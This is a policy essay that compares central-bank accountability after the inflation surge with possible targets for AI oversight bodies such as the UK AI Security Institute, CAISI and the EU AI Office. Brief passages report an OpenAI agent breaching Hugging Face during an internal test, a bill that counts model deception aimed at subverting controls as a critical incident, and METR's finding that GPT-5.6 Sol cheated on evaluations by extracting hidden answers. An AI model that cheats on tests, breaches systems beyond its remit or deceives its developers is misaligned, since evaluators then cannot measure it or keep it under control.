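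Several witnesses told the Lords committee that the Bank had missed a warning sign in the money supply. Annual growth in a broad measure of money rose from 4.8 per cent in January 2020 to 13.4 per cent by the end of the year, but the Bank didn't discuss it in its regular policy reports until August 2022. Andrew Bailey, the Governor, replied that lending had not picked up and that households and companies were saving much of the money. The economist Stephen King answered that they began spending it when lockdowns ended.

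The committee thought that officials had been too ready to agree with one another. It pointed out that nobody on the Monetary Policy Committee voted for a higher interest rate until November 2021. There had been a little dissent before then, when Andy Haldane, the Bank's chief economist at the time, voted in May and June that year to buy fewer bonds.

### Did a crowded remit distract the Bank?

The Lords committee also blamed the Bank's growing list of duties, saying it "jeopardises the Bank's ability to prioritise price and financial stability". John Vickers, a former chief economist at the Bank, told the committee that extra aims weaken the sense that officials are concentrating on inflation. Paul Tucker said that giving speeches on other subjects leaves senior people less time for their main job.

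Other witnesses disagreed. Ricardo Reis, of the London School of Economics, saw "no smoking gun evidence" that the wider remit had distracted the Bank or changed its monetary policy. Donald Kohn, who had served on the Financial Policy Committee for ten years, said its secondary objective had never led the committee away from its primary one. An economist quoted in City AM's *How to fix the Bank of England* blamed poor models and a lack of imagination instead.

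The sceptics have the stronger case on interest rates. Chris Giles, then economics editor of the *Financial Times*, told the peers that it was hard to find a rate decision that the secondary objective had changed. Bailey and the chair of the Bank's board discussed a list of about 31 matters that officials must "have regard" to, but both were talking about the committee that supervises banks, which does not set interest rates. Bailey did concede that such lists take time and complicate policy.

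The Treasury replied that both policy committees have complex roles, which their remits should reflect. Jeremy Hunt, then Chancellor, admitted that the Treasury "could probably do better" at simplifying the letters.

### Was the Federal Reserve waiting for jobs?

French Hill and other Republicans cite the inflation surge as a reason to give the Fed a single goal. Their argument is strongest if the employment goal delayed the first rate rise, and the Fed's announcements give some evidence that it did.

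In September 2020 the Fed promised to keep its interest rate near zero until it judged that employment had reached its maximum, and until inflation had reached 2 per cent and was on track to go moderately higher. It had also just decided to respond to "shortfalls" from maximum employment rather than to "deviations" in either direction, so a very tight labour market was no longer enough reason to raise rates. In December 2021, when consumer prices had risen by 6.8 per cent in a year, the rate-setting committee announced that inflation had been above 2 per cent for some time and that it expected to keep rates near zero until employment reached its maximum. A central bank with price stability as its only goal would have struggled to justify that announcement.

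The Congressional Research Service puts most of the blame on a mistaken forecast. In June 2021, Fed officials expected inflation of 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in 2022, but it averaged 6.5 per cent. Most of them also expected to leave rates near zero until at least the end of 2022, so they evidently thought inflation would fall without a rate rise. A single-goal bank that believed the same forecast would have waited too. The Research Service accepts that the employment goal may have made the Fed hesitate in the spring of 2021, when unemployment was about 6 per cent, but thinks the goal should have stopped mattering late that year, after unemployment fell below 5 per cent.

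The December announcement suggests that the employment condition mattered for a little longer. It may have delayed the first rate rise by up to three months, from December to March. But interest rates work too slowly for a rise in December to have done much about inflation that peaked the following June. Higher rates would have helped more in the spring and summer of 2021. A low inflation forecast and a weak labour market were both reasons to wait then, so nobody can tell which mattered more.

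The Bank of England offers a partial check, because the law makes price stability its first goal. In November 2021 most of its Monetary Policy Committee voted to leave interest rates unchanged. They wanted to see what happened to jobs after the government stopped paying the wages of furloughed workers. Bailey told the Lords committee that officials had been "puzzled by the labour market" that autumn. They were watching jobs for signs of future inflation, rather than as a goal equal to price stability, but uncertainty about jobs still gave them a reason to wait.

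A subtler argument for a single goal is that officials who care about jobs may be too quick to believe a forecast that lets them keep rates low. This is plausible and hard to disprove, but British and European officials made much the same forecast under mandates that put prices first, and so did most private economists.

Another explanation for the delay is political. According to the House Financial Services Committee, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga said at the July 2026 hearing that the delay had fed fears of "foot-dragging" by the Biden administration. Jerome Powell, then Fed Chairman, stopped calling inflation "transitory" on 30 November 2021, eight days after Joe Biden announced that he would nominate Powell for a second term. The timing fits Huizenga's suspicion, but inflation had also just passed 6 per cent, which was reason enough for Powell to change his mind.

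The Fed's 2025 strategy review didn't settle the question. Officials dropped the word "shortfalls" and the promise to make up for low inflation, and Powell admitted there had been "nothing intentional or moderate" about the inflation that followed the 2020 strategy. But officials had excluded the 2 per cent target from the review, and the committee whose strategy was under review also approved the new one.

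### Who kept their jobs

None of the four central bank heads lost office over inflation. Two of them came up for reappointment while it was high, and both got another term.

| Economy | Was the head up for reappointment? | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Yes. The finance minister reappointed Adrian Orr in November 2022 | Parliament removed the employment goal |
| United States | Yes. The Senate confirmed Jerome Powell in May 2022 | The Fed rewrote its strategy |
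| United Kingdom | No. Andrew Bailey has a single eight-year term | The Bank changed its forecasting; the target stayed the same |
| Euro area | No. Christine Lagarde has a single eight-year term | The ECB reviewed its strategy and kept its target |

The Senate confirmed Powell by 80 votes to 19, a day after official figures showed inflation at 8.3 per cent. On the day of the vote, he said in an interview that with perfect hindsight it would probably have been better to raise rates a little sooner. Orr was reappointed two days before his bank published its review. Willis became finance minister a year later and changed the bank's goal but left Orr in place. Orr resigned in March 2025, after a dispute over the bank's budget.

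Only the two banks whose laws put prices first therefore had heads who could not be reappointed. Long single terms protect officials from ministers who want lower interest rates, but they also remove the easiest way to penalise poor results, which is to refuse reappointment. Dismissal is much harder. The ECB's president can lose her job early only if the EU's highest court finds that she is guilty of serious misconduct or no longer meets the conditions for holding it, so missing an inflation target is not grounds for dismissal.

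Officials' reputations did suffer, which counts as a consequence under Bovens's definition. The Bank of England regularly asks the public how well it is setting interest rates to control inflation. Before the pandemic, satisfied people outnumbered dissatisfied ones by about 30 percentage points. By August 2023, dissatisfied people outnumbered satisfied ones by 21 points, the worst result in the survey's history.

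The closest case to a governor losing his job over inflation was in Australia, where the central bank had a broad mandate. Philip Lowe, its Governor, said repeatedly in 2021 that he did not expect to raise interest rates until 2024. He raised them in May 2022 and later apologised to people who had borrowed because of what he had said. In 2023 the government replaced him with his deputy when his seven-year term ended, although his two predecessors had each served ten years. Ministers did not say inflation was the reason. The 2024 date probably hurt Lowe more than the missed inflation target did, because homeowners could easily check it against their mortgage bills.

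Voters were harsher on politicians. The governing party lost power in New Zealand in 2023, and in Britain and the United States in 2024, after campaigns in which the cost of living was a major issue. Ministers had given up control of interest rates but were still blamed for inflation. This was partly fair. Lord Macpherson, formerly the Treasury's most senior official, told the House of Lords that excess demand in Britain had been as much the Treasury's responsibility as the Bank of England's, because the government had borrowed and spent too freely.

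## What are today's AI oversight bodies told to achieve?

In 2022 anyone could see that central banks had missed their inflation targets, though people argued about why. No one could check an AI oversight body in the same way today, because none of the laws, official statements and proposals discussed here sets a measurable target for the overseer's own results. Several contain figures, but these determine which companies a rule covers, how large a fine can be or how long a review may last.

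A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and their mistakes can hurt outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test, an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

Governments can restrain AI companies, but they sometimes do it without a published standard. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Thomas recounts how the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading developer, to disable a new model. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. A president with that much discretion could also go easy on a company he likes. A body that checks company leaders would therefore need protection from both the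 companies and the government of the day, and officials who are that protected need a stated goal that others can judge them by.

### Britain narrows the subject

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside a government department, with no Act of Parliament fixing its goals. Its mission, according to its founding document, was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. An MP could check progress on this by asking whether ministers had learned of a dangerous capability before the public did, but the government attached no figure or deadline to the mission.

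In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or commit fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said its work would not change.

The new remit covers fewer subjects, but the institute's success is no easier to measure. The institute tests models and publishes research but has no legal power to block a release. If a model it had tested later helped someone attack a hospital, its director could say that the institute's job was to understand the risk and that the company had chosen to release the model.

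### Two jobs for the American centre

The US body has a broader mandate. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure. His department told it to look for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

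CAISI therefore has to find dangers in American products and help those products succeed, and nobody has ranked the two jobs. A director who cleared a dangerous model too quickly could say that delay would have harmed innovation. Federal Reserve officials can make a similar defence, but at least one of their goals has a numerical target. FedScoop reports that Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, so a Commerce Secretary can also rewrite its goals in a press release.

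Members of Congress proposed several ways to change this in 2026. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill to put CAISI into law with $100 million a year. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a summary from Trahan's office, lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the bill would define. The phrase matters because somebody has to decide how much safety is enough, as the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee did when it chose 13 per cent for bank capital.

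In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would leave most of that decision to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) says the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. Under the bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026), licensed private assessors would judge the "adequacy" of the largest developers' plans. Congress would leave an official to define adequacy, much as it leaves the Fed to define maximum employment. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, who would have little of a Fed governor's independence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions.

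The bill defines a "critical safety incident" to include theft of a model, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a planned evaluation and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", so someone must judge whether a case meets that standard before outsiders can count it.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, but the figures in the bill all apply to companies, not to the department. The bill covers a system only if a company offers it to others, it cost over $100 million in computing to train, and it earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days or face fines of up to $2 million a day. The bill also leaves out incidents during structured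 testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face breach, disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in a test.

One bill would set a deadline for the overseer itself. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. It would require developers to let the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, examine powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and if the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model. This standard is clear and has a real consequence, but it measures speed, so an agency judged by it has a reason to neglect the quality of its reviews, like the teacher paid by test scores.

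None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte.

### Europe lists many harms

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of the existing bodies. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, so it is separate from the companies it oversees but not from the government that appoints its managers. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market.

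The Act defines systemic risk by its effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It doesn't rank these concerns, and supporting innovation is among its other purposes. The mandate is therefore about as broad as the European Central Bank's secondary objective, but has no primary objective above it.

The best-known threshold in this part of the Act applies the rules on systemic risk presumptively to any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That measures how much computing a developer used, not whether the Office has made anybody safer. Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, each company that signs sets the criteria for acceptable risk by which it will be judged, though the Office can challenge them. The Act also requires the Commission to evaluate the Office by August 2028, although the Office is part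 of the Commission.

### Auditors by law and auditors by promise

American states have concentrated on outside checks of AI companies. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026), Illinois requires safety audits and new California laws create an "AI auditor validation process". A state can use such a process to exclude unqualified auditors, but it still has to decide what a good audit would find.

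Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to "adequately address the risks". Without such a requirement, a company can promise little, keep its promises and pass its audit. The group's blueprint, published in August (ARI 2026), would hold every covered developer's plan to minimum federal standards that define adequacy. Auditors would then have a firmer standard for judging companies, but not yet one for judging the officials who wrote it.

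California's earlier frontier law, from 2025, contains the nearest thing to a measure of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. This definition establishes which dangers developers should plan for, but it doesn't give any official a target for how rare such incidents should be.

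State laws may not last in their present form. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the sponsor's summary of the July FRONTIER Act named Illinois's SB-315 among the laws the bill would override. Trahan's outline of 19 November, however, would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

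The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints the accord's main wording. The companies undertook to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended" and that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The promise about hacking is more useful to a critic, because a break-in has a date and a victim. But "intended" refers to the company's own intentions, which outsiders would have to learn. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so passing could mean different things for different companies.

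Read in the same way as the central bank laws, the main texts compare as follows:

| Body or text | Goals | Ranked? | Who makes the standard precise? | What do its figures measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Understand serious risks to security | One broad goal | Ministers and the institute | It has none |
| US CAISI | Secure AI systems; American innovation | No | The Commerce Secretary | It has none |
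| EU AI Office | Limit many kinds of systemic risk; support innovation | No | Companies first, then the Commission | Size of models, size of fines |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Adequate safety plans | One broad goal | The new Under Secretary | Mainly deadlines |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Find dangerous capabilities before release | One broad goal | The Commerce Department, with defence and intelligence officials | Length of reviews |
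| White House accord | Models that behave as intended | No | Each company | It has none |

All six mandates are broad by the definition used for central banks. Some have only one goal, but none has a goal with an agreed numerical measure.

Some of the standards may not be public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August 2026 on what followed a White House meeting with the leading AI companies, which was called to end confusion over how their models are regulated. If the rulebook is private, Parliament and the public cannot use it to judge the officials who apply it.

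### A Finra for AI

The most popular American proposal of 2026 would create a new kind of body for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra). Finra is a private organisation that stockbrokers fund and have to join. It writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas suggested an AI version in April, and Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, put forward their own in June and July.

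Under Google's plan, companies would submit models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a body that would answer to the SEC, though it was unclear what tests the body would require.

Thomas's practical case for a private body is that it could match the pay of good AI engineers and could revise its rules faster than a government agency. He puts that pay at roughly $1 million a year, which Congress will not let a civil servant earn. He would pay for the body through a charge on companies that supply computing power, so that no single AI developer could threaten to cut off its funding.

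Thomas argues that since the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so making an agency formally independent no longer protects it. The protection would have to come from the new body's nonprofit board, whose members the president does not appoint and cannot dismiss. Independent members would outnumber those from industry by two or three. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. AI developers would elect the industry members, and each new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independent members.

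This would protect the decision-makers better than their decisions. American courts do not let a private body's rules bind anyone without government approval, so a supervising agency would have to approve each rule. The president could dismiss that agency's head. Thomas would restrain the supervisor by requiring public comment, written reasons and review by judges. Presidents can also pressure private boards. In November 2026 Nvidia's directors reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned, and Lau and colleagues report that Trump had lobbied the directors directly.

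The board could also come to favour the industry. Thomas cites Finra's board, with 12 public members and 10 from industry, as a model. But Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports that Finra has asked the SEC to let industry hold the majority. The site is small and the report needs confirmation, but if it is right, Finra is trying to give up its public majority, the feature Thomas most wants to copy.

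The history of stock exchange regulation is another reason for doubt. An essay from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, recalls that an SEC chairman once promised to let the exchanges govern themselves while the government kept a "shotgun" behind the door. Congress found gaps in that arrangement and in 1975 gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules. The essay predicts the same for an AI body powerful enough to block a product worth billions. Private people would be exercising public power if the government supervised the body loosely, and close supervision would bring back the delays that the design was meant to avoid.

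Cato instead proposes several smaller bodies, each attached to an existing agency. One for cyber risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. Published performance measures would show which bodies were too lenient or too strict. This resembles Paul Tucker's advice to give each mission its own objective and committee, and it should make blame easier to assign. Cato concedes that it also gives companies a reason to seek out the most lenient examiner.

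Other critics doubt that an industry-funded body should do the job at all. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, would give such bodies a narrow role beneath public oversight. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", a point that applies to every design here.

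Thomas would give the board a single aim, to write and enforce rules "against catastrophic AI risk", but he proposes no way to tell whether it is succeeding. His one technical figure, 10²⁶ operations in training, only determines who must join. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains why a better figure is hard to find. There is "no settled science of frontier assessment", it says: models soon score near the top of each test, results are reported without margins of error, and a certificate can go out of date when the system changes. It calls for neutral funding for the work of defining "safe", so that companies do not fund the standard that applies to them.

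In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed building up CAISI rather than creating a new body. Khan (2026) reviewed the plan provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and found that it underspecified the measurement methods and thresholds.

### Borrowing from the Federal Reserve

Few of these proposals mention central banks. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (2026), a private draft by Fred Lumiere, does, and it proposes a Federal AI Safety Commission. AIpolis' *A civic framework for the age of AI*, which presents the plan, describes the commission's independence as "one step beyond" the Federal Reserve's. The commission would fund itself. Its seven members would serve staggered 14-year terms, as Fed governors do, and a president could dismiss them only for cause.

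That last protection may offer little security if Thomas is right about the president's powers. Supporters of presidential control often make an exception for the Fed because economists consider its independence crucial to the economy. The Regulatory Review's *A New Era at the Federal Reserve?* reports that the legal scholar Lev Menand rejects this exception as inconsistent. Even if courts accept the exception for the Fed, an AI commission would need to persuade them that it deserved one too.

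Lumiere's commission would have what AIpolis calls a "clear mandate" to certify models before release, monitor emerging risks and publish safety assessments. The commission could complete these tasks, certifying every model on time and publishing every assessment, and Congress would still not know whether the certification standard was too strict or too lax. The plan copies the Fed's long terms and its freedom from yearly budgets, but has no counterpart to the 2 per cent inflation target.

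## What target could be written for an AI overseer?

Inflation works as a target because someone other than the central bank measures it, usually a statistics office that publishes a figure every month or quarter. People who have never read a central bank's law also understand what rising prices are. The bank can move inflation, though slowly, by changing interest rates. An official who misses the target can't easily hide it, and critics can fairly hold her responsible for the results over several years.

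An AI overseer's target could be a maximum chance of catastrophe, capability thresholds, a limit on how fast AI progresses, a maximum number of serious incidents, or a limit on who can use the strongest systems unobserved. None of these comfortably passes all four tests. The targets that are easiest to measure tend to be the least directly related to the harm people fear.

### A ceiling on the chance of catastrophe

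The most direct target would be a numerical limit on the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how other dangerous industries set limits based on how likely and how severe an event would be. In aviation, the chance of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. The paper doesn't argue that such limits should be the only test of acceptable risk in AI.

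A legislature could use the first nuclear figure and tell the overseer to keep the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 in 10,000. It could take its definition of a catastrophe from California's 2025 law. Voters would understand the target, but nobody could tell from results whether the overseer had met it.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is p every year. The chance of n straight years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, such a record rules out only values of p that would have made it less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n when n is large. After 100 years without a catastrophe, the yearly chance could still be 3 per cent. Confirming from results alone that the chance is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

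An overseer who kept the annual risk of catastrophe at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would have a 99.9 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. One who let the risk rise to 1 in 100 would still have a 90 per cent chance, so after a decade their records would most likely be identical. A catastrophe would be strong evidence that an overseer had missed the target, but the target is supposed to give warning before one happens.

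Aviation has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A fleet flying 50 million hours a year would need 60 years without a catastrophic failure to confirm a rate as low as one per billion flight hours. Engineers therefore calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and engines, which fail often enough to measure. No comparable rates exist for the ways an AI system might escape control or help someone build a weapon.

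The calculation also assumes that p stays the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster because the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He is surely right, but this makes the target harder to check. A year without a disaster is evidence about that year's models, which companies may already have replaced.

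Companies could also make a risk ceiling easier to meet by changing the baseline that risk is measured against. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many organisations now assess marginal risk, the difference a new model makes relative to a chosen baseline, and developers choose different baselines. Suppose attackers have a 5 per cent chance of success with existing tools, and each new model raises that chance by one percentage point. If each model were compared only with the one before it, every model would stay within a two-point limit, but after five models the chance would have doubled to 10 per cent.

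A ceiling could still be useful for stating how much risk a legislature will accept. It would also force officials to publish and defend their estimates. But Parliament would judge the officials' reasoning, as it does with the Bank of England's estimate of how much capital banks need, rather than compare a result with a target.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

AI companies mostly avoid the problem by measuring what a model can do instead of how likely it is to cause harm. They set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model requires extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls capability a proxy for risk, since the threshold doesn't express how likely or severe the harm would be.

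Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants laws to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency, such as the US government's CAISI, would set the thresholds. His essay includes no figures for them.

*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework as too permissive, impossible to measure and subject to an escape clause. The post proposes a different target, which would halt development when an independent body judges that a model's *time horizon* has passed two months. METR, which tests AI models, measures this horizon as the time a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of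 completing.

A time horizon sounds like something an outsider could check, but METR's attempt to measure one in June 2026 went badly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates, depending on how it treated the cheating:

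| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

If two months means about 350 working hours, the usual method puts the model at roughly a thirtieth of the proposed limit. If cheating counts as success, the model might be above or below the limit. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other evidence, including test scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

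METR was also less independent of OpenAI than a statistics office is of a central bank. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, received two official scores on a different test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9 per cent, at a lower cost, with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving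 the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations.

If a law required extra safeguards above 80 per cent, the choice of harness would decide whether they applied to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol with those features turned on. A test that disables a product's normal features may understate what the product can do, so OpenAI had a respectable argument, as New Zealand's central bank did when it preferred "underlying" inflation. But if high scores brought extra legal requirements, OpenAI would have good reason to want regulators to use the 62.7 per cent score, even if it advertised the 99.9 per cent one.

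ARC Prize now reports both results with labels, but people sometimes drop the labels when they repeat the results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the 99.9 per cent figure circulated beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits to making the same comparison.

Even a reliable threshold would be a rule for companies, and officials would still need a target of their own. Parliament could judge the overseer by the share of models above the threshold that had the required safeguards in place before anyone used them. That share is measurable, but it wouldn't show whether the safeguards worked. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports mandatory testing, worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that required tests and audits could lack "teeth". He also sees no obvious way to specify a risk report that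 a determined company couldn't game.

According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A target of zero such systems is clear, but an official would need a test for "too powerful" that worked before anyone had built the system.

### A speed limit

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of automated AI development and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that September, Amodei called for limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly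 reduce the danger, if companies used the time to make models safer.

A limit on the speed of AI progress requires a way to measure that progress. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a legislature had set a limit of 10 points a year. The best score should then have reached only about 161, so the overseer would have missed its target by 6 points.

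The limit could be derived from Amodei's aim if anyone knew where the critical level was. If it were 20 points away, the industry would reach it in 15 months at 16 points a year and in two years at 10, so a limit of 10 would delay it by nine months. A delay of a full year would require a limit of about 9 points. But nobody knows whether the distance is 20 points or 60, and a point on the index doesn't correspond to anything voters can observe, such as a rise in the price of bread.

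An AI overseer has no tool as direct as a central bank's interest rate, though Amodei has suggested one that might come close. He would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.

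Suppose each new generation of models takes six months and adds 8 points to the index, or 16 points a year. If a 60-day wait delayed every generation by two months, progress would fall to 12 points a year. A 90-day wait would reduce it to about 10.7, close to the invented limit. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. Companies could also make each generation a bigger advance in response.

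The overseer might not control the fastest developer either. If a Chinese company set the record, an American agency could miss its target even if every American company followed the rules. And the index can include only models that someone has tested. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers would appear to slow down, though its progress might be speeding up.

A measure of how much AI research the models themselves do would be closer to Amodei's worry. Anthropic published one in September, reporting that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. But Anthropic defined what counts as leading and used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI also relied on its own measurements when it announced that it had built an "automated research intern". If a law capped the models' share of research at 30 per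 cent, a manager could stay under the cap by having a person approve each day's plan and reclassifying the work as assistance.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing down. A common speed limit could protect a leader from being overtaken. That is a good reason for someone else to choose the limit, as Walsh recommended when central bankers asked for narrow goals, though it doesn't make the proposal insincere or wrong. Amodei seems to accept part of this argument, since he wants binding law and says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

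### Counting incidents

The public can understand a break-in or a stolen model more easily than an index. Amodei's outline for a law would require companies to report serious incidents, and the FRONTIER Act already defines a "critical safety incident". A target based on the yearly total of incidents, used here only as an illustration, would look sensible but could punish the overseer for good work.

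Suppose 40 serious incidents happen in one year and companies report half of them. The next year, the overseer persuades companies to fix their worst faults and to report 90 per cent of incidents. Only 30 incidents happen, but the published total rises from 20 to 27. The overseer has to explain why she missed her target even though she improved both safety and honesty, and she could have met it by asking companies fewer questions.

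Companies have reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. Commercial aviation in the United States partly solves this problem by separating reporting from punishment. Pilots can send confidential reports to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator. An AI reporting system could work similarly, but confidential reports are less useful for holding the overseer publicly accountable.

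Amodei's other solution is to put outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that these evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". They could count incidents without waiting for the company to report them. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, though Mowshowitz writes that companies are not giving them the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

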